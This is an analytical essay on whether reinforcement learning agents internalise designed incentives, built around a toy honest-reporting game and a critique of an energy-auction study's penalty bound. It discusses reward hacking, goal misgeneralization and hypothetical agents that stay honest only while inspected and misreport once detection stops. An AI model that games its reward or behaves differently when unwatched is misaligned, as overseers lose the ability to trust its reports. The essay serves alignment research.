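# Testing whether reinforcement learning agents internalise a designed incentive structure

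## Designed incentives, learning agents and the settings that shape training

In mechanism design, a branch of economics, a designer decides what people should do, such as report their costs honestly, and then looks for payments and penalties that make it in their best interest to do so. Reinforcement learning methods train software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Researchers now combine the two by writing the rules of a market or a reporting scheme, turning the payments into scores, training programs on those scores, and checking whether the programs behave honestly, as the theory predicts.

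In *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement*, Shao, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) trained simulated electricity traders under a penalty for false bids. The smallest penalty that produced honest bidding followed their formula closely, and they took this as strong support for the view that the agents "internalize the designed incentive structure". A match like this shows that training produced the predicted behaviour, but further evidence is needed to show what in the trained agent responds to the incentive, or whether anything does.

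The question matters more now that economists and safety researchers propose mechanism design as a tool for aligning AI systems, or getting them to act as people intend. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) look for rules under which an AI agent with unknown preferences (which may be no more than a shorthand for coherent choices) does best by being honest about its abilities and following instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports this work. In its research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, it asks for mechanisms that direct strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria. A project by Bergemann, Morris and colleagues is also among the first 60 grantees of its £27 million programme, announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Such mechanisms help only if trained agents respond to incentives roughly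 as the theory assumes.

### Mechanisms and honest reporting

A mechanism is the set of rules that turns agents' reports or actions into outcomes, payments and penalties. It is incentive compatible when no agent gains by misreporting or disobeying. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins a single item and pays the second-highest bid. Garrido-Merchán (2026) illustrates it with numbers in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a book-length comparison of game theory and reinforcement learning. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and the best rival bid is 7. Bidding 10 wins the item at a price of 7, for a surplus of 3. Bidding 12 wins at the same price, so exaggerating gains nothing, and bidding 5 loses the item and the surplus. If the bidder instead values the item at 5, bidding honestly loses the auction and costs nothing, while bidding 8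 wins the item at a price of 7, for a loss of 2.

This works because a bidder's own bid decides only whether they win. The price depends on someone else's bid, so lying cannot get the bidder a better price. Bidding honestly is best whatever the other bidders do, which economists call a dominant strategy.

A Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. An example is a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, with two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bidder who bid their full value would earn nothing by winning, so bidders bid less, and in equilibrium each bids half their value. This is the best reply to a rival who does the same, but it may be a poor reply to a rival who bids differently. An equilibrium can also leave every player worse off than another outcome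 would. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. When both cooperate, each player could still gain 2 by defecting alone, and this forgone gain is the player's regret.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule extends the second-price idea to many items and many kinds of outcome. It picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss that its presence causes the others. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a bidder who wins an item worth 6 to it pays 4, because the other bidders get a total of 5 and could have had 9 if that bidder were absent. Each agent's payoff then rises and falls with the total value to all agents, which makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, as in the second-price auction.

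### The reporting game

The VCG guarantee holds only if the operator computes the exact best outcome, which can take too long. Shao and colleagues consider a market in which household devices trade electricity every few minutes and the operator settles for an outcome worth at least a fraction α of the best one. A trader can then gain by misreporting, but never by more than (1 − α)C, where C limits how much any one trader can affect the total value. To deter this, the operator charges a penalty Π in the same round whenever it detects a false bid, which happens with probability ρ. Misreporting loses money on average once Π exceeds (1 − α)C/ρ.

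If (1 − α)C = 3, for instance with α = 0.7 and C = 10, and ρ = 0.8, the threshold is 3/0.8 = 3.75. These values define a much simpler game than the electricity market. In each round, an agent learns a private fact, such as how much electricity it has to sell, and either reports it honestly or misreports it. An honest report earns 0. Misreporting gains 3, but an inspector catches it with probability 0.8 and then imposes the penalty Π. Any number of agents can play side by side because one agent's payoff does not depend on another's report. The gain from misreporting is exactly 3 in this game, whereas 3 would only be an upper limit in the electricity market, so honesty has the higher expected payoff here exactly when Π is above 3.75.

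The margin is the expected payoff of honesty minus that of misreporting, which is 0.8Π − 3.

| Penalty Π | Expected penalty, 0.8Π | Margin | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | −1.4 | Misreporting |
| 3.8 | 3.04 | 0.04 | Honesty, barely |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | Honesty |

A perfect optimiser would treat the last two rows alike, since any positive margin makes honesty best, but an agent that learns from samples cannot. At Π = 3.8, a misreport yields 3 if it goes undetected and −0.8 if the inspector catches it. The average payoff is −0.04, with a standard deviation of 1.52, so it would take about 5,800 misreports for the average to be two standard errors below zero, compared with 16 at Π = 5.

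The reasoning behind the game goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to two AI models, a solver that produces answers and an auditor that checks them. Its "deterrence margin" is the probability of an audit times the reward lost on being caught, minus the gain from misbehaving, which is the margin above in different symbols. Unlike the reporting game, the paper has an auditor that also learns. Each audit reduces the auditor's reward, so it has less reason to check when the solver behaves well. With a gain of 3 and a penalty of 5, the formula gives an equilibrium audit probability of 0.6, the point at which misbehaviour breaks even. The reporting game holds detection at 0.8 whatever the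 agents do, which is a considerable simplification.

### How training produces a policy

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes its environment, acts and receives a reward. Its policy maps observations to probabilities over actions. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

In a policy-gradient method, the agent plays a batch of rounds with its current policy. For each action it took, the algorithm estimates an advantage, which is how much better the result was than the usual result in that situation. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The update follows the average of ∇ log π(a|s) · Â, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s and Â is the estimated advantage.

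If the policy in the reporting game has a single adjustable number θ, which sets the probability p of an honest report through a logistic (S-shaped) curve, the expected push on θ is p(1 − p) times the margin. The push towards honesty is 25 times weaker at Π = 3.8 than at Π = 5, even though honesty is the right answer in both cases. The push also weakens as the policy becomes one-sided. It is about 25 times weaker at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5, because an agent that almost never reports honestly gets almost no experience of doing so. A policy that drifts into misreporting early can therefore stay there for a long time, even when the penalty is high enough to make misreporting a mistake.

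Shao and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* so that an agent could learn several times from the same batch of experience without changing its policy too sharply. The algorithm divides the new probability of each action by the old one and gives no further credit for improvement once that ratio leaves a set range, which was 0.8 to 1.2 in their best-scoring version. If honesty had probability 0.5 and turned out well, raising it beyond 0.6 would earn no more credit in that round of updates. Across seven simulated robot tasks, the algorithm averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping removes the incentive to leave the range, but the ratio can still do so, and the textbook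 treatment in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns against reading the range as a hard limit.

Anyone running PPO must also choose settings unrelated to the mechanism, such as the entropy coefficient β. Entropy measures how random a policy is. With two actions, it is highest when the agent chooses each half the time and zero when it always chooses the same one. An entropy bonus, weighted by β, is added to what training maximises so that the agent keeps trying alternatives. Shao and colleagues used values of β from 0.005 to 0.02. In effect, the bonus adds a reward for randomness that is not in the designer's rules, and in the reporting game it pulls p towards one half whatever the penalty is.

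Network width is the number of units in each hidden layer, the layers between the network's input and its output. A wider network can represent more complicated policies. Schulman and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 units for the robot tasks, and the electricity traders' networks had two layers of 64 or 128 units. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random initialisation and sampling. Runs that differ only in their seed start from different weights, go through different rounds, and may end up with different policies. Schulman and colleagues ran three seeds per task.

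These choices can determine the outcome. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to these settings and to initialisation, and that they can settle on a suboptimal policy without any diagnostic sign. An agent that misreports at Π = 5 may therefore have explored too little or had an unlucky initialisation, even if the penalty was large enough.

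### A dictionary between the two fields, and where it breaks

Much of the vocabulary of game theory has a counterpart in reinforcement learning. Garrido-Merchán discusses these pairs at length. The table lists the ones that matter here, using the reporting game as an example.

| Game theory | Reinforcement learning | In the reporting game |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Reward function plus environment rules | The gain, the inspector and the penalty |
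| Payment rule | Reward function | 3 for a misreport, less Π if caught |
| Mixed strategy | Stochastic policy | The probability of an honest report |
| Best response | Greedy policy improvement | Honesty when Π exceeds 3.75 |
| Nash equilibrium | No agent's improvement step changes its policy | Everyone honest when Π exceeds 3.75 |
| Failed incentive compatibility | Reward hacking | Misreporting at Π = 2 |

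Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designer did not want. The last row is the most useful in practice. An agent that learns to misreport at Π = 2 has not malfunctioned, because the designer's rules reward misreporting, and more training would only make it misreport more reliably. Some words have different meanings in economics and reinforcement learning. Rawat points out that an economist's "model" specifies preferences, beliefs, constraints and an equilibrium concept, whereas in reinforcement learning a "model" describes how the environment moves from state to state and what rewards it gives.

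The dictionary breaks down over how agents arrive at their behaviour, because training may never reach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for both to randomise. Learners whose policies cannot randomise will keep cycling for as long as training lasts, and Garrido-Merchán warns that a flat learning curve in such a run is a sign of cycling, not convergence. When all agents learn at once, each one's environment also keeps changing, so guarantees for a single learner facing fixed opponents no longer apply.

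Even when training settles, the payoffs may not determine where. In the stag hunt, a hunter who goes for hares always earns 3, while one who goes for the stag earns 4 if the other hunter does too and 1 otherwise. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria. Garrido-Merchán calculates that a noisy learning rule, as the noise shrinks, ends up at the hare equilibrium with probability 0.99995, although both hunters would prefer the stag equilibrium. More data or a larger network would not change this, because the selection comes from the learning rule.

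The reporting game avoids these complications because one choice is always dominant away from the threshold. However, mechanism design assumes that agents choose whatever is best for them under the rules, and training need not produce such agents. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that under policy-gradient methods such as PPO, reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become something the agent pursues. For example, if an agent receives reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object in sight, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for seeking reward. One commenter on the essay agreed that trained policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything, but was sceptical of the particular deviations Turner described, since gradient descent does search for policies that achieve a lot of reward.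 This objection is stronger for behaviour during training, where low-reward habits tend to disappear, than for behaviour after conditions change.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid the dispute by calling a behaviour "incentivized" only when the training signal locally raises its probability. They make no claim that the model reasons about rewards. In that sense Π = 5 incentivises honesty in the reporting game, but this does not establish what the resulting agent would do under another penalty. If the policy does not observe Π, the penalty affects it only through the rewards it receives in training. If the weights are then frozen and the penalty is cut to 2, the agent goes on reporting as before, although misreporting would now earn 1.4 more reward. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposal for building incentives into personal AI assistants, states the general rule that an incentive that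 does not enter the agent's decision problem has no effect on behaviour, however it is described.

Even if the policy can observe Π, honest reporting in training does not show that it has internalised the incentive. The Alignment Forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that, for AI systems in general, very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. For example, two agents trained at Π = 5 might both report honestly every time. If one agent's network in effect compares 0.8Π with 3 and the other's ignores Π, only the first agent will misreport at Π = 2.

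## Deciding what "internalised" means before training

An experimenter who reports that agents "internalised" an incentive may mean that they came to value the rewarded behaviour, or that they took the payoffs into account. If the designer removes the penalty for misreporting, an agent that values honesty stays honest, but an agent that responds to the payoffs starts to misreport, because misreporting now gains 3 and is no longer penalised. Unless the experimenter chooses one meaning before training, they can report either result as a success.

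### Two senses of one word

The value sense of "internalised" is common in psychology and in research on social norms. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021), a study of how cooperation evolves, treats conscience as norm internalisation backed by guilt and shame, which keep people following a norm "from the inside" when punishment is imperfect.

Economists usually use "internalise" in a different sense. A factory internalises the cost of its pollution when a tax makes it pay that cost, and it would have no reason to limit its pollution if the tax ended. Shao and colleagues use the word this way when they note that VCG payments "internalize externalities", and their conclusion about the electricity traders is most naturally read in the same sense.

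Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built agents to fit the value sense of "internalised". Their learner moves around a small grid with three obstacles, and a simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves, and training continues. An ordinary PPO agent soon stops reaching the square, which is the right response to the remaining rewards because moving now brings only penalties.

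The other agent has an extra network, which learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the situation and the action. Once the caregiver has gone, the agent learns from these predictions instead. Across ten seeds, it kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. In another test, agents moved from grids with one obstacle to grids with five. Those that kept learning from their own predictions did better than copies with frozen weights, and not significantly worse than agents that still received the real reward. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the square, which required the agent to move a boulder out of the way first. After the caregiver left, the agent with the internal reward kept helping, and the ordinary agent stopped.

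The same design would work in the reporting game. A network trained to predict penalties at Π = 5 would learn the average penalty for a misreport, 0.8 × 5 = 4. After the real penalty was removed, the agent would still subtract 4 from its reward for a misreport that gains 3, so honesty would remain better by 1. The prediction has to be fairly accurate, though. If the network had learned a penalty of only 2.5, misreporting would be better by 0.5, and further training would teach the agent to misreport. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner saw a failure of this kind when they trained the predictor on a twelfth of the data. The agent's internal reward rose while the agent reached the goal less often, and in one example it learned to move in loops.

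These agents kept their values because their designers gave them a component that went on supplying the reward. An ordinary PPO agent has no such component. If it stays honest for a while after the penalty ends, this is probably because one-sided policies are slow to change.

### Five claims and the evidence each needs

Choosing a sense still leaves open how much the experimenter is claiming. At least five different claims can stand behind the word.

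| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Agents behave as the theory predicts in the conditions they trained in | The share of honest reports at each trained penalty, across seeds |
| No profitable deviation | No agent could earn more by changing only its own policy | A search for the best alternative policy, and its payoff |
| Retraining | New agents trained under another incentive behave differently, as predicted | Separate training runs, for instance at Π = 2 and Π = 5 |
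| Frozen policy | A trained policy adjusts when it learns that the incentive has changed | The behaviour of fixed weights after a change that the policy can observe |
| Representation | The network encodes the incentive, and its actions depend on that encoding | Measurements inside the network, and edits there that change the behaviour |

Evidence that an agent has little to gain by deviating can be very weak evidence that it behaves as the theory predicts, and vice versa. At Π = 3.8, an agent that always misreports does the opposite of what the theory predicts but gives up only 0.04 a round. At Π = 50 the margin is 37, so an agent that reports honestly 98% of the time appears to match the prediction well but gives up 0.74 a round.

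The retraining claim concerns the whole process of training under an incentive. It can hold even for policies that never observe the penalty, because training at Π = 2 and at Π = 5 will produce different behaviour. Shao and colleagues' traders observed inputs such as their battery charge, recent prices and the time of day, but neither the penalty nor the probability of detection. A frozen trader therefore had no direct way to adjust to a new penalty, however well retrained traders matched the formula.

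A retraining test should also start from fresh networks. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then retrained copies of them to reach a different object. Across more than 100 training histories, agents still preferred features of the original object after retraining, even when the new object did not share them. When the two objects shared a feature, swapping the order of training could significantly change the agent's final preferences. An agent moved from Π = 5 to Π = 2 might likewise keep some honesty from its earlier training, so its behaviour would be weak evidence about the effect of the incentive at Π = 2.

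The representation claim is the hardest to define precisely. Any policy that responds to Π must carry some information about Π from input to action, so saying that the network represents the penalty adds little to a successful frozen-policy test. The claim becomes substantial when researchers name a quantity, such as the expected penalty 0.8Π, and predict that editing it inside the network will change the report.

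Finding the penalty encoded in a network is not sufficient, because the network could encode it accurately and still act without regard to it. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) similarly distinguishes learning what a norm requires from being motivated to comply. Its simulated agents infer norms from how others behave, without any punishment, and the discussion notes that agents with no inner cost of violation might still comply because they expect punishment. A good model of behaviour also cannot establish that the network represents the penalty. Brown and Young predicted their agents' preferences from a handful of variables that change over a simulated training history, but they fitted the model to behaviour and did not read the variables from the networks.

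### Three agents that look alike at Π = 5

Suppose three frozen policies can observe the size of the penalty, which reports it applies to, and how likely detection is. The first reports honestly whatever it observes. The second avoids any report that could draw a penalty, however small, and chooses the report with the larger payoff when none can be penalised. The third maximises expected payoff. At Π = 5, all three report honestly in every round.

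| | Π = 5 | Π cut to 2 | Detection stops | Honest reports draw the penalty of 5 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra payoff from misreporting | −1 | 1.4 | 3 | 7 |
| Honest by habit | Honest | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| Avoids penalties | Honest | Honest | Misreports | Misreports |
| Maximises payoff | Honest | Misreports | Misreports | Misreports |

Cutting the penalty to 2 identifies the payoff maximiser but does not distinguish habit from penalty avoidance. An experimenter who ran only this test and saw honest reports might conclude that the agent had come to value honesty, even if it would misreport once the inspector left. Stopping detection separates habit from penalty avoidance, but only because this penalty avoider takes the larger payoff when it cannot be penalised. An agent that avoided whatever the rules forbid, enforced or not, would stay honest. Moving the penalty to honest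 reports removes this ambiguity because both kinds of penalty avoider would then misreport.

Training at Π = 5 gives no reason to expect one of these agents over the others. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the same point about rival predictions that powerful AI systems will pursue reward itself, follow a patchwork of context-dependent habits, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Training would reward the behaviour of all three kinds of system.

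In an example from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025), a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works nearly as well as "go to the cheese". The paper calls a training situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the intended one. Such a situation never provides a training signal against pursuing the substitute. In the reporting game, Π = 5 is non-distinguishing for all three agents, so more training there would not help.

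Adding a few rounds at Π = 2 may not help much either. The habitually honest agent forgoes 1.4 in each such round, but if these rounds make up 1% of training, the average loss is only 0.014 a round. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when situations that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one are rare compared with the error that training tolerates, a policy can be close to optimal in training and still pursue the wrong goal afterwards. They had more success with methods that seek out training situations where the agent's regret is high, although some agents still learned the wrong goal.

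### Reward, agency and preferences

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* is the main argument against assuming that reinforcement learning produces the payoff maximiser because the algorithm increases payoff. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If the task is honest reporting, the agent faces this choice at Π = 2, and the payoff maximiser takes the reward.

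Besides the red goal object, Turner gives the example of evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, although most people's goals are about other things. These examples show that payoff maximisation does not follow from the training method alone, but they do not rule it out. For example, a policy-gradient method can train a network with memory that learns from rewards as it acts and pursues them. In slides from 2026 on what reward corresponds to in natural agents, de Font Reaulx describes a related tension. Theorists want reward to be both a simple signal that updates behaviour and something the agent tries to achieve, but one thing may not be able to be both.

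*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent without depending on what reward is, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper's main example is a mouse on an icy three-square grid. The mouse chooses left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the cheese moves mostly to the left and the mouse knows this, it should start going left, and this change of policy is evidence that the cheese was a reason for its choice.

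By this definition, the process of training a reinforcement learning system counts as an agent, because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy. The learned policy generally does not, because its weights are frozen and it will not adapt. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the existing thermostat would carry on as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. The retraining claim and the frozen-policy claim differ in the same way, so success at one is poor evidence for the other. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans usually adapt when told of a change, and a frozen policy that can observe the penalty might meet a similar standard.

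Kenton and colleagues also give a test for whether an agent values something for its own sake. The experimenter cuts the link between that thing and its later effects, then checks whether the agent still responds to changes in it. In the reporting game, the experimenter could set the penalty to zero while the inspector keeps catching misreports. An agent that minded detection only because of the penalty would then ignore the detection rate, whereas one that still reported more honestly when detection was more likely would be treating detection as bad in itself.

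Bergemann and colleagues start their theory from preferences and consider two views of what preferences are. On the literal view, an AI system's preferences are its rewards, so anyone who knew the payoffs of the reporting game would know that the agent will misreport at Π = 2. But they point out that the rewards behind modern AI systems, and the preferences that emerge from them, are complex and opaque. On the as-if view, preferences only summarise coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are consistent enough, an economist can describe them as maximising some utility function, whatever happens inside the system.

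The as-if view is less demanding, but it makes honest reports at Π = 5 uninformative. They are consistent with a utility function based on honesty, on avoiding penalties or on payoffs, so the experimenter has to observe choices under other incentives to tell these apart. The as-if view also requires the agent's preferences to be coherent, which an experimenter can check. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for about 90% of the pairs they had held back, although nothing in training required consistent preferences. Some of those preferences were left over from an earlier stage of training, so an agent can be fairly coherent without having the preferences that its latest rewards would suggest.

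### When the behaviour is enough

Honest behaviour is all a designer needs if the gain, the penalty and the detection rate will stay as they were in training, the agents will not learn any further, and testing has covered the situations they will meet. "The agents report honestly under these conditions" is then a complete and useful finding, and calling the incentive internalised adds nothing to it. A designer who will train new agents whenever the rules change also needs the retraining claim, but nothing more. Bergemann and colleagues make a similar point when they observe that an auctioneer can raise revenue without understanding how the human brain produces choices.

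The auctioneer has an advantage over this designer, though, because human bidders can read new rules and adapt to them, while a frozen policy may do neither. This is a problem when the designer plans to steer agents already in use by adjusting the penalty, or when there is an unplanned change in conditions. Suppose electricity becomes scarce for a day and the gain from misreporting doubles to 6. The threshold rises to 6/0.8 = 7.5, so Π = 5 is no longer enough. Agents that maximise payoff and can observe the change will misreport, while habitually honest ones will not.

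So whether agents should respond to incentives depends on what the designer needs. A designer who worries that inspections will sometimes fail should want agents that act from habit or value honesty, while one who wants to control agents through the penalty needs them to respond to it. Habit is less dependable if agents keep learning after deployment. The ordinary agents in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment kept learning and lost their good behaviour.

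### Writing the claim down in advance

A short written claim should state which sense of "internalised" it uses, the training conditions, what the policy can observe, how the incentive changes, the predicted behaviour and the result that would refute the prediction. The table gives one such claim for each sense in the reporting game, with 20 seeds per claim.

| | Honesty as a value | Payoffs taken in |
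|---|---|---|
| Claim | Agents stay honest without a penalty, even as they go on learning | Frozen agents follow the expected penalty |
| Training | Π = 5, detection 0.8 | Π from 0 to 10, leaving out 4 to 6; detection from 0.2 to 1; new values every round |
| Agent observes | Π and the detection rate | Π and the detection rate |
| Change | Set Π to 0 and continue training until the agent has misreported 1,000 times | Freeze the weights, set Π to 5, and test at detection rates of 0.8 and 0.4 |
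| Prediction | At least 95% honest reports at the end, in 18 or more seeds | At least 95% honest reports at 0.8 and at most 5% at 0.4, in 18 or more seeds |
| Refuted if | Three or more seeds fall short | Three or more seeds miss either figure |

The designer can choose other cut-offs, as long as the choice comes before the results.

Training continues during the test of honesty as a value because a frozen policy that ignores the penalty would pass without valuing anything. The test counts misreports instead of rounds so that an agent can't pass just because it hasn't yet learned that misreporting brings more reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's results suggest that an ordinary PPO agent would fail this test and one with an accurate internal reward would pass.

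The payoff test varies the penalty during training because an agent trained only at Π = 5 could not learn how the penalty relates to its behaviour, so its failure to adjust would be unsurprising. Training leaves out penalties from 4 to 6 so that the test conditions are new. At Π = 5, the margin is 1 when detection is 0.8 and −1 when it is 0.4, so a payoff maximiser should switch from honesty to misreporting. An agent that had learned only to be honest when the penalty is large would report honestly at both detection rates, and the claim would fail.

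## Comparing behaviour with theory: the energy-auction study

Shao and colleagues compared how honestly their simulated electricity traders bid with what a formula predicted, and concluded that the agreement "strongly supports that MARL agents internalize the designed incentive structure". MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn at the same time. The agreement supports this conclusion only if three conditions hold, and there are grounds to doubt each one: the formula predicts the curve they measured, traders in the simulated auction can profit by lying, and the measure of honesty does not rise for reasons unrelated to the auction.

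### The market and the four experimental plans

*Truthful Double Auctions under Approximate VCG* (Shao and Shimizu, 2025), an account of the same study, gives the proof and most of the settings. Between 6 and 12 households with solar generation and batteries trade in a double auction, where both buyers and sellers submit bids. A typical episode has 24 slots of 15 minutes. In each slot, a household observes its net load (expected demand minus generation), its battery charge, the last price and traded quantity, the time of day and some recent net loads. It then bids a price and a quantity.

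The operator picks an allocation worth about α times the best one and sets VCG-style payments. It also compares each household's price with its true marginal valuation, which is what one more unit of electricity is worth to it. If the two differ by more than a tolerance ε, the household pays the penalty Π. Detection was certain in the baseline setting (ρ = 1). The reward is the trading payoff minus any penalty, and a discount factor γ sets how much later slots count in training.

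The experiments are based on a theorem that honest reporting is a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever Π exceeds (1 − α)C/ρ. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that holds after any history of play. C is an upper bound on the change in total welfare if one household stopped trading and the rest of the allocation stayed the same. Welfare is the buyers' total value minus the sellers' total cost.

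| Plan | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| A | α from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1; ε of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 | The honest share of bids rose with α and with ε, with a sharp transition |
| B | Π at half, one and two times a baseline Π₀; γ of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 | Honest share below 0.7 for several γ at the lowest penalty, above 0.9 at the highest |
| C | Π, separately for each α and ε | Smallest sufficient penalty usually 3 to 4 times Π₀ at α near 0.5, often below Π₀ near 0.9 |
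| D | Entropy coefficient of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02; network width of 64 and 128 | Too little entropy left persistent misreports; width had only mild effects |

Plan C comes closest to testing the formula. For each combination of α and ε, Shao and Shimizu raised the penalty in coarse steps, sometimes refined the result with a binary search, and then froze the policies to evaluate them. They recorded the smallest penalty at which more than 90% of bids were within ε of the true valuation and welfare was within about 10% of what honest bidding would have produced.

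### What the theorem predicts about the smallest penalty

The theorem gives a penalty large enough to deter lying, but a smaller one might also work, because (1 − α)C is only an upper bound on the gain from lying, and the actual gain may be much lower.

Suppose that the gain of 3 in the reporting game were only an upper bound and the best lie gained 1. Lying would then stop being profitable at Π = 1/0.8 = 1.25, while the formula would still give 3.75. Agents that became honest at 1.25 would be consistent with the theorem, but if they became honest only at 3.75, their behaviour would need another explanation, because they would have kept telling lies that lost money.

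So the theorem does not predict that the smallest sufficient penalty will closely match the formula. A payoff maximiser would produce a close match only if the best available lie gained nearly the full (1 − α)C at every α. Shao and Shimizu do not report a calculation of this gain.

The ceiling itself is also wrong. The usual way to derive one starts from a result that Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, prove in a few lines. Under VCG-style payments, an agent receives the total reported value of the outcome to everyone else, plus an amount that its own report cannot affect. Adding the agent's own value gives

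payoff = total welfare of the chosen outcome + a term the agent cannot influence,

where welfare counts the agent's true value and the others' reported values. Every agent therefore wants the outcome with the highest total welfare, which is why honesty is best under exact VCG. If the operator uses an imperfect algorithm, an agent's only reason to lie is to steer the algorithm to a better outcome than it would otherwise have found.

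Let W* be the highest possible welfare. An honest report leads to an outcome worth at least αW*, and no report can lead to one worth more than W*, so a bidder can gain at most (1 − α)W* by lying. Kothari, Parkes and Suri (2002) prove the same limit in different notation in *Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions*. For example, if the best outcome is worth at most 1.25 times the chosen one, α is 0.8 and no bidder can gain more than a fifth of W*.

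This limit depends on the welfare of the whole market. Shao and Shimizu derive it too, but then replace W* with C, the contribution of a single household. They justify this by saying that the welfare of the other households does not depend on the liar's report. However, that welfare depends on the outcome, which the lie is meant to change.

For example, suppose α = 0.9 and a market has 100 buyers who each value one unit of electricity at 1, and 100 sellers who can each supply one unit at no cost. Clearing all 100 trades gives a total welfare of 100. If any one participant dropped out, welfare would fall by at most 1, so C = 1. Suppose the algorithm leaves out the same ten buyers whenever the other 90 trades are worth at least 0.9 of the best outcome, and otherwise clears every trade. When everyone is honest, the 90 trades are worth exactly 0.9 of the best outcome, so the algorithm clears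 only those 90.

One of the ten excluded buyers now bids 1.01. The best outcome appears to be worth 100.01, and 0.9 of that is 90.009, so 90 trades are no longer enough and the algorithm clears all 100. The buyer gets a unit worth 1, and the payment rule also credits the buyer with the rise in everyone else's total value from 90 to 99, so the lie gains 10. This is within the general limit of 0.1 × 100 = 10, but (1 − α)C is only 0.1. Even if the lie were certain to be detected, a penalty of 1, ten times the theorem's threshold, would still leave it profitable by 9.

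The liar also overstated its value by only 0.01. At a tolerance of 0.5, the strictest in the study, the operator would not penalise this bid, so no value of Π would deter it. In the proof, the operator detects any misreport with probability ρ, whereas the simulated operator ignores misreports within ε and checks only the price, not the quantity.

Using C instead of W* makes less difference in a small market like the simulated one. If values and costs are proportional to quantity, W* can be at most six times C with 12 households, because every trade needs a buyer and a seller, and the scarcer side has at most six households. In a market with thousands of households, W* could be thousands of times C.

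The experiments could not have exposed this mistake because both limits are proportional to 1 − α, so a measured curve with the right shape fits either. Only the height of the curve could distinguish them, but Shao and Shimizu report no value for C and express the penalties in Plan C as multiples of Π₀.

Nisan and Ronen's result also implies that, when everyone else is honest, an agent can gain by lying only if the lie increases total welfare, as the lie above did, from 90 to 100. Their proposed "second chance" mechanism uses this to remove the reason for lying. Agents report honestly but can also suggest other inputs for the algorithm to try, and the operator keeps the best result.

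Shao and Shimizu report that welfare moved the other way in the simulations, with the loss relative to honest bidding shrinking as α rose, along with the misreports. Such losses would be expected if many of the misreports were errors. They are not decisive evidence of this, because several households lying at once can reduce welfare even if each lie would be profitable on its own.

### Whether lying paid in the simulator

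Shao and Shimizu simulated the operator by computing the best allocation and then "thinning or scaling" the traded quantities until welfare was about α times the best, instead of running a real approximation algorithm. They describe this as deliberately synthetic. It let them set α directly, but whether any lie is profitable depends on how the operator reduces the quantities.

Suppose the operator multiplies every quantity by α, and each household's value is proportional to quantity. Each household then gets α times the value it would get under exact VCG. Payments also shrink by the factor α, because the operator calculates them from the other households' values. The payoff from any report is therefore α times its payoff under exact VCG. Honest reporting still gives the highest payoff, as it does under exact VCG, because multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change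 which is highest.

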